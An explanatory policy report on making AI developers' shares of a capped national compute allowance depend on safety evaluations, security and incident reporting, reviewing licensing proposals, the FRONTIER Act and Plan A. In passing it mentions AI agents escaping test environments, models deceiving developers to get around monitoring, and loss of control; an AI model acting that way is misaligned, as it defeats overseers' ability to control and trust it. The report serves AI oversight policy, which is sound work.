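# Making AI developers' shares of a capped national compute allowance depend on their safety practices

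## What a national compute allowance is and how safety conditions could attach to it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, usually measured in chips, chip-hours or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a very large training run takes roughly 10^26 of them. A compute cap would be a binding limit on the compute that the world, or one country, may use for specified AI work. Under an international cap, each country's national compute allowance would be the part of the total it may use in each period. Someone in that country would then have to divide the allowance among the companies that want it, and a company's share would be the amount it may use.

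A government could auction the allowance, distribute it in proportion to past use, or split it equally. It could also make each developer's share depend on how carefully it tests its models, how well it protects them from theft, and whether it discloses failures. No government appears to run such a scheme as of December 2026. The evidence on how one would work comes from proposals and from older schemes, such as broadcast licensing and drug quotas, in which an agency tied a scarce permission to the holder's behaviour.

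### Why compute, and how well it tracks danger

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) singles out compute as an unusually good point for governments to intervene. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Because chips are physical objects, their owner can deny people access to them, whereas algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing operations are easy to count, and very few companies can make the chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the advanced logic chips inside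 them, and ASML is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip production depends on.

Counting the compute used in a training run is simple. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run. Real runs get less than the maximum out of each chip. A developer can make the estimate before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

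Compute is a much rougher guide to danger, which is what a regulator cares about. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer errors, and tend to become more capable, as their training compute grows. They accept that some high-compute models pose little concern and that some low-compute models could do serious harm. Work after the main training run weakens the link further, because it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, even though fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent of the main run's compute.

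Algorithms also keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer whose share is fixed in FLOP could after three years reach a level of capability that would originally have required 27 times as much compute, so leaving the cap unchanged would in effect relax it.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find models worth examining, and should generally not use it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. A cap relies more heavily on compute, because compute is what the government rations. Safety conditions could make up for some of the crudeness of this measure by letting the regulator consider what a developer does with its computing operations as well as how many it uses.

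### From a global cap to one developer's share

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to halt progress toward AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty has the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts training in three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. So is further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.
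- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government has to report the run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve it in writing. (The commentary on this article speaks of reporting without approval, so the drafting is not consistent.)
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

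They also apply to each training run separately. Nothing in the articles on training, chips and chip use stops a country from hosting a thousand approved runs of 10^23 FLOP, which together would use a hundred times the compute of the largest legal run. The draft therefore gives a country no total to divide, which is the main reason it doesn't settle how a country would divide one. The same articles make each government answerable for every developer on its territory but give no rule for choosing between developers. The closest the draft comes to a total is letting the coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit how many AI chips factories make in a year, but somebody would still have to decide who gets the chips.

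Suppose a treaty allowed one country 10^27 FLOP a year for training. A single developer could use all of it in one run, or ten developers could use 10^26 FLOP each. The other countries in the treaty might not mind how it was divided. A real agreement would probably limit both the annual total and the size of each run, because a limit on the total alone would permit one enormous run, and a limit on run size alone would permit any number of medium-sized runs.

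The rules would also have to specify whether the allowance covers running models as well as training them. The proposal by Scher and colleagues mostly does not restrict running existing models. If a cap covered that too, a developer's share would determine how many customers it could serve, and developers would compete much harder for shares.

### Three kinds of safety condition

A safety condition is a requirement that a developer must meet to receive or keep a share. Such requirements fall under safety evaluations, security and incident reporting, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a version of each. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. As Heim and Koessler set out, the provider of such a model has to evaluate it, protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious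 incidents. Attached to a compute share, the same duties might look like this:

- A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. The regulator could release half of a developer's share at the start of a run and the rest only after seeing tests of whether the half-trained model can break into computer systems unaided.
- A security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The developer might have to let outside specialists attempt a break-in and then fix whatever they find.
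- An incident-reporting rule might give the developer three days to tell the regulator about a theft, or about an AI agent that got out of its test environment.

Incident reporting is an awkward condition to set, because if every reported incident shrinks a developer's share, the developer has a strong reason to overlook incidents. A sensible rule would penalise concealment and late reports, but would not base shares on the number of incidents.

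The EU AI Act shows that legislators can write safety duties into law and tie them to a quantity of compute. It provides little evidence about whether such duties would work as a basis for dividing a scarce resource, because they apply to models on the European market and a provider that neglects them does not lose compute to a rival.

### Where a condition can bite

The same requirement has different effects depending on what the developer loses by failing it. It can be a condition of eligibility, so that a developer must meet it before getting any share. The treaty draft has a similar rule for individual runs, which the coalition's technical body may refuse if its staff do not get proper access to the training data.

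A condition can instead affect the size of a developer's share, so that developers with better safety practices get more compute. The draft's training limits include no such condition, since every developer faces the same ceiling.

A safety condition can restrict what a developer does with its compute. Scher and colleagues would limit mid-sized training runs to a list of approved techniques, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A domestic regulator could let a developer with weak security keep serving its existing models but bar it from training new ones.

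Finally, a developer can lose a share it already holds. Under the draft, the technical body can order a pause in a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, and operators must switch chips off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. A national regulator could suspend a developer's share for a month, reduce it the next year, or withdraw it permanently.

The regulator decides whether a developer is eligible for a share of the allowance early, when it may know little about the model the developer will build. By the time it considers withdrawing that share, it knows much more, but the developer has already built data centres and signed up customers. Developers would therefore fear withdrawal, but officials would probably hesitate to carry it out.

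### What scarcity adds to ordinary licensing

Giving one applicant an ordinary licence doesn't stop others from getting one. If ten pharmacies meet the standard, all ten can open. Several proposals would license the training of large AI models in this way, with no limit on the number of licences.

Under a capped allowance, a larger share for one developer leaves less for the others. Suppose four developers each hold 25 units of a 100-unit allowance, and one fails a security inspection. If the regulator divides the failed developer's units equally among the other three, each of their shares grows by a third. The country uses as much compute as before, so the public is safer only if the three recipients are more careful than the developer that lost its share. Reallocation also gives developers a reason to want their rivals to fail. This could help the regulator find lapses, because competitors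 are well placed to spot them, but it also gives developers a reason to exaggerate those lapses and to lobby for tests that they happen to pass.

The regulator could retire the 25 units instead. Nobody's share grows, and risky activity actually falls. But the country then uses only 75 of the 100 units the treaty allows it, while foreign rivals may use all of theirs, so the government will be reluctant to fail any developer. As a compromise, the regulator could hold the units in reserve and return them once the developer has fixed the problem.

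Whichever course the regulator takes, its safety rulings also affect competition between developers. A developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If officials take four months to read one company's safety case and four weeks to read another's, they have affected competition even if they haven't yet ruled on either.

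Scarcity also creates a problem that licensing does not have, because a pass-fail safety test doesn't determine how much compute each passing developer gets. If all four developers pass and together want 200 units, the regulator needs a second rule to divide the 100 available. One option is a formula that converts safety scores into amounts of compute.

### Metering a share and cutting it off

A regulator can enforce shares only if it can tell how much compute each developer has used. The simplest source is reports from data centres. In the treaty draft, any cluster with more capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments file a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, within 120 days. They update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves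 chips. Multiplying registered chips by time gives an upper limit on the compute their user could have used. Smaller clusters can go unregistered because they are slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already meter customers' usage for billing. Sastry and colleagues include compulsory reporting by cloud providers and developers among their policy options. A regulator could go further and require providers to stop serving a developer that has used up its share. It would need to add up usage across providers and subsidiaries, because splitting work among them is the obvious way to evade the limit.

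The most direct method is to build the limit into the hardware. A chip would work for a set period, or a set number of operations, and then stop until it received a new digital licence. The regulator would withdraw a developer's share by not renewing the licence. Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware as an option, and the treaty draft provides for remote deactivation. The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues, using estimates from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, expect a version that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state to take two to five years to develop, with cruder versions possible in months. In the meantime, they would rely on resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running declared workloads to check the declarations.

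### Leverage over developers, and the risk of capture

The main argument for conditional shares is that they give the regulator more leverage than fines do. A fine takes money from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), while a smaller share takes away compute it needs to stay at the frontier, and the regulator can apply that pressure before a model exists. Conditional shares may also change developers' incentives. Without them, a company that delays a training run to test its model falls behind companies that don't, whereas under this scheme careful testing could earn it more compute.

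The case against the scheme is that established firms would end up running it, or at least benefiting from it. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer regulation toward their own interests. It would likely happen because established firms employ many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator would need their help to write the tests. Heim and Koessler point out that because training compute tracks cost, a compute threshold can spare some developers with fewer resources. That protects a university laboratory but does less for a mid-sized company that wants to reach the frontier and needs a share of an allowance that established firms already hold.

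Discretion, an official's freedom to use judgment where no published rule determines the result, is a separate worry because it can hurt incumbents too. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) describes repeated clashes between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic, in which the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. Whether or not those decisions were justified, officials with power over compute shares could do similar damage by giving a company a low safety score. Sastry and colleagues count centralised power among the main risks of governing compute, and recommend substantive and procedural safeguards for every control.

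The leverage and the danger both grow with the value of a share, so it is hard to get the leverage without the danger. It therefore matters a lot how much of a safety condition published rules can settle in advance. Deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to write as rules, but it is much harder to write a rule for judging whether an evaluation has ruled out a dangerous ability.

### The politics at the end of 2026

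In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The kind of metering described above would be one such tool. The letter does not ask for a slowdown or a cap.

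In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk went further and called for a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea within days. According to Scribner, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already has tremendous power over these companies. China's foreign ministry also criticised the calls. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A compute cap would invite that charge of self-interest again, which is close to the capture argument, because the companies asking for restraint would be among the main claimants for shares. Several bills were before Congress, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an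 AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but what they have agreed so far is a long way from a shared limit on compute. In late September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

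The US government has moved faster on evaluating AI models than on capping compute. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious frontier AI bills: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluations regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A regulator with working evaluations and outside auditors would have much of what it needs to set safety conditions, but it would not yet have a capped allowance to attach them to.

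## Proposals to license the training of large AI models

A licensing requirement would make it illegal to train an AI model above a certain size without a regulator's permission. Campaigners, researchers and two US senators have proposed one since 2023, but neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted the idea. The proposals are relevant to compute shares because they specify what a developer should show before it trains a large model. A regulator dividing a national allowance would have to ask developers for much the same things.

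### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to study advanced AI, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed one. The applicant must submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use, including procedures for shutting it down if it poses unacceptable risks. Test results aren't required because there is no model to test yet. In another version of the proposal, meant for any country, ControlAI asks for plans that match the commitments AI companies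 made at the 2024 Seoul summit. ControlAI doesn't explain how officials would tell a good plan from a bad one.

Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 320 NVIDIA A100 chips. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years, so the licence would cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model by themselves. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from spreading one run across several facilities. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

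Under ControlAI's proposal, companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence. They would declare what the product is for and which sectors it will serve. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capabilities. ControlAI included this tier partly to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use.

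ControlAI states that only developers and operators that meet safety requirements can proceed, which implies a power to refuse. The proposal contains no grounds for refusal, no deadline for decisions and no route of appeal. Its powers over existing systems are more explicit. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and in the version for any country ControlAI adds that the regulator could take away a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it for breaking any of four prohibitions:

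- AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with worrying capabilities unless there is a safety case for it.
- AI must not be able to escape its designated environment, or to reach outside systems to a degree the regulator considers unsafe.
- AI should not improve or develop other AI systems.

These prohibitions apply to models of any size. The last one would be very hard to enforce now. Leading developers are automating parts of their own research, which was the subject of July's open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so a regulator that read the prohibition literally could act against all of them at once. In practice it would have to choose whom to punish, and that kind of discretion makes companies nervous.

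ControlAI proposes a regulator structured to limit political control. Senate-confirmed commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from licensed companies could pay for the regulator's work. This might help it decide applications quickly, but it would also make the regulator depend on the companies it judges.

The scheme has no limit on the number of licences or on total compute.

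### Compute in exchange for compliance

The proposal closest to a safety-dependent share is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggests that governments could allow only companies that comply with frontier AI regulation to accumulate large concentrations of advanced chips. A company that refused oversight could then not gather enough chips for a frontier training run.

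ControlAI's regulator would refuse permission for a training run, whereas Belfield's would deny the developer the chips needed to carry it out. Denying chips helps with enforcement because it prevents an illegal run, which a developer with its own large data centre could otherwise start and try to hide.

The oversight itself would become stricter over time, in four areas:

- **Risk assessment before training.** Companies start by notifying the government of planned runs. Later they might submit a safety case covering the model's expected capabilities, information security and testing plans, with independent assessors reviewing it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.
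- **Security.** Companies first describe their protections and later meet fixed standards. Belfield points to a scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. In 2024 no company had reached SL3, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.
- **Data centre audits.** Auditors receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres use their chips. One method is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.
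- **Release.** Companies share their safety test results, then give outside evaluators access to the model. The regulator could eventually decide whether to authorise release, or ask for more tests and safeguards first.

Belfield sometimes makes access to chips conditional on participation and sometimes on compliance. A company that cooperates with every inspection but has mediocre security would keep its access under the first rule but might lose it under the second. Belfield doesn't say how serious a failing would have to be for a company to lose access, or whether a company could get fewer chips instead of none.

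A related problem is that the biggest developers already own a lot of chips. The government could control only new purchases unless it confiscated those chips. That may still give it enough leverage. Belfield reports that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, and that another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of NVIDIA H100-equivalent chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. If training runs grow anything like that fast, a developer that cannot buy new chips will fall behind within a few years.

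Belfield would apply the same bargain to whole countries. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulation, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Governments would then have their own reason to enforce the conditions strictly, because leniency toward one company could endanger the whole country's chip supply. Under an international compute cap, a treaty could create a similar incentive by making each country's allowance depend on how well it enforces safety conditions.

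The scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need very large concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case weakens if scaling stops working, if algorithms improve a great deal, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. The scheme also relies on a market shortage of chips rather than a legal limit, so a company that meets the conditions can buy as many as it can afford.

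### History: the proposals of 2023

Both schemes build on ideas from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting by their developers, and possibly licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Congress has not enacted the framework.

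### Approval and disclosure

Lawmakers have so far preferred to make developers disclose what they do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before training a model.

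The EU's rules for general-purpose models require the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the model, report serious incidents and reduce the risk. The European Commission can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. The provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, but it does not need the Commission's permission to train the model.

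The US House of Representatives has been considering a federal version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for bigger companies. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes risk thresholds, protection of model weights and plans for incidents. Each year they would hire an independent auditor to check whether they had followed it.

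The developer writes most of its own standard, within minimum requirements that the Commerce Department sets, so it could pass the annual audit without being safe. The very largest companies would face a harder test, because they would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe its response in writing, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. An unfavourable opinion does not automatically stop training.

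The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also have to summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models, normally every three months.

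One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day. The requirement resembles a training licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, so a company with terrible safety practices could file it as easily as a careful one.

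A separate part of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to ten years in prison.

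None of these laws or bills makes permission to train depend on showing that safety is adequate. A developer that needs a licence must wait until the regulator is satisfied, whereas one subject to an emergency power can continue until the regulator finds a danger. If officials need four months to understand a new model, a licence applicant spends those months waiting, while a developer under the FRONTIER Act could finish training. Requiring approval therefore protects the public better when officials are unsure, but delays developers more when officials are slow.

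The July bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party assessment or incident reports. Its definition of third-party assessment includes requirements to obtain certification or other approval as a condition of training a model, so a state probably could not create a training licence that relied on outside assessors.

The bill has not become law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It became H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley,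 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had cleared 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised version before Congress in early December may differ from the July text in some of these details.

### Do compute thresholds age too quickly?

Most licensing proposals use training compute to decide which models need a licence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this approach was already failing by 2025.

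Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering, instead of relying on the much larger training run that many people had expected for its next frontier model. The model did better the more computation it spent on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less than the 10^26 FLOP that would have triggered SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as compute gets cheaper, which leaves the regulator less attention for each one.

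Supporters of thresholds can reply that somebody will update them. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems, and ControlAI would have an expert board set the number. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review its thresholds at least every two years, but the official could only raise them. Raising them would exempt ordinary models that were covered unintentionally, but it would not extend coverage to small models with dangerous abilities.

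Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating the threshold is enough, because no value works well if training compute stops predicting what a model can do. They also find no better measurable property of models to use in place of compute. Regulating models directly for their dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Their criticism seems weaker against using compute only as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

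### Can regulators judge safety well enough?

A regulator that approves training needs a way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the dangerous properties of AI models as murky and contested. For example, researchers have produced experiments in which models seem to deceive their developers, but disagree about whether models would behave the same way elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

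Uncertain test results are a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure. They are still worth publishing, because other researchers can examine them, but a licensing official has to use them to approve or refuse a training run. The official also has to decide before the model exists, and so must rely on the developer's plans, its record and tests of earlier models.

Belfield expects evaluations to supply evidence about how serious the risks are, so governments could begin testing before people agree on that. He also proposes starting with notification and moving to approval later, which gives evaluators time to improve. Another reply is that a licence can depend on things officials can already check. An inspector can find out whether a company restricts access to its model weights or reported a break-in on time, even if nobody can prove that its next model will be safe. A licence on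 those terms would be easier to defend in court, but it would not stop a company with good security from training a dangerous model.

### Does licensing concentrate power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. They also argued that concentration creates safety risks, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect everyone who depends on it.

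Belfield answers that cost has already concentrated the field. He expects frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, which no university, start-up or open-source group could afford, so regulation at the frontier affects only the biggest technology companies and their partners. He adds that compliance would cost these companies a small fraction of what they spend on development.

The reply works only while the threshold stays near the frontier. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a tenth of the compute used in a very large training run, and more developers would be able to reach it each year as costs fall. A cap on total compute would weaken the reply further, because raising the money would no longer be enough to train a large model. The regulator's power also creates a risk of political favouritism. ControlAI's bipartisan commission is a partial safeguard against this,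 but Belfield's discussion of domestic regulation includes no comparable safeguard.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying rules to companies above a certain size. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models do, so such a rule should need fewer updates than one based on models.

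They also argue that many serious risks don't arise from any single model, so a licence for one training run might not cover them. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its internal systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A company might also have a very capable agent that lacks specialised knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

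A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that any attempt to split up would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. In that case, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but not sufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

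Their argument is about whom to regulate and leaves open how strict the rules should be. The requirements they mention range from disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspections of nuclear power plants, so licensing companies is compatible with their approach. The FRONTIER Act mixes approaches. It defines frontier models by compute but uses revenue and spending to decide which companies face the stricter duties.

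Company-level rules suit a compute share fairly well, because a company would hold the share and weak security at the company endangers every model it trains. The regulator would still face the difficulties of counting compute, since it would have to measure compute to ration it.

### When a licence also carries a quantity

If a licence allowed its holder to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute this year, the rules for counting compute would matter more than under a simple threshold. Only developers close to a threshold care exactly what counts, whereas every licence holder would care if each operation used up part of a valuable allowance.

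Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that the regulator would then have to answer, including whether generating artificial training data counts, whether lost compute counts twice when a developer restarts a failed run from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. The regulator could avoid most of these questions by rationing chip-hours for all purposes, since a chip-hour counts the same whatever the chip is doing. Chip-hours could be counted under ControlAI's compute licence, which would already require data centres to track their hardware and identify their customers.

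Some rules about what counts against a developer's share would affect safety directly. Evaluations use compute, so if they came out of the share, each extra test would leave less for training. A developer that abandoned a run after a worrying test result would lose all the compute it had used on that run. The regulator could exempt evaluations and refund part of the compute when a developer stops a run for safety reasons, but it would then have to check that developers weren't reporting ordinary training as testing, or ordinary failures as safety stops.

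A regulator can consider applications for ordinary licences as they arrive, but doing so under a fixed compute cap would favour whoever applies first, which could encourage hasty safety plans. An annual round would let officials compare applicants, but a developer that missed it might have to wait a year unless the regulator had kept some compute in reserve. Applicants would also need to justify the amount they asked for, since a safety plan that is adequate for a run of 10^25 FLOP may be inadequate for one a hundred times larger.

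A suspension would harm a developer more under a capped allowance. If unused compute expired at the end of the year, a 90-day order could take away about a quarter of the developer's annual share, even if the government later decided that its model was safe. If the developer could carry the unused compute forward, the order would only delay when it used that compute. The rules for shares would also have to fit with the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill makes that power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. A compute regulator could perhaps still reduce a developer's share for late incident reports, but it would need an express exception from Congress to cut off a developer because its model was about to cause a disaster.

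Finally, outside verifiers would come under more pressure. Under the bill, each company chooses its own verifier, and companies would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier if a favourable report also brought more compute. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the government can revoke their licences if the models they verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, but the regulator might do better to assign verifiers itself.

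## The AI Futures Project's proposals for dividing compute, 2026

The licensing schemes of ControlAI and Belfield set no limit on total compute, so they don't need a way to divide it. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published two designs that come closer to dividing a capped total. One caps the compute a country can build and auctions it among companies. The other regulates what each company uses its compute for, without changing the company's total.

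The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a successor, *AI 2040*, which tells the story of Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend Plan A but do not predict it. They give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

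### Plan A: tradable permits to build compute

In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Each lets the other inspect its data centres and caps its own total production of compute and robots. Under the terms quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the state divides this total by auctioning permits to build compute or robots, and companies can then trade the permits freely. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

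Plan A therefore sets a national total and allocates it by price, while the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has no national total and no rule for dividing one. The quoted terms do not tie the number of permits a developer can buy to its safety record.

These permits also differ from an annual share measured in FLOP because they allow a company to build chips that will run for years. Once a regulator has sold such a permit, it has less to withhold if the developer later becomes careless. The regulator can stop the developer from expanding, but could cut its existing compute only by switching off machines the developer has already paid for.

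The economists Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the wealth from AI. They treat the permits as a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. They expect the permits to be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because the state collects the money before anyone builds anything. A small group would still own the chips.

The dividend could create political pressure to raise the cap. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, says that the state pegs the dividend to compute and that it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. Voters with that much at stake would probably want the government to sell more permits. The treaty offers some protection, because China would have to agree to a higher cap.

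### What else a permit holder would owe

Plan A addresses safety by placing duties on everyone who runs large numbers of chips. In Alexander's account, factories may ship AI chips only to licensed customers, who must keep them in data centres that the rival country's auditors can inspect. The plan also limits how capable anyone's models may be, and both countries raise that limit at the same time and rate.

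Developers would also give up most of their research secrets. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an unofficial summary, says that frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Plan A advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use them and anyone who downloads a model can strip its safeguards. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Conversations with customers would stay private.

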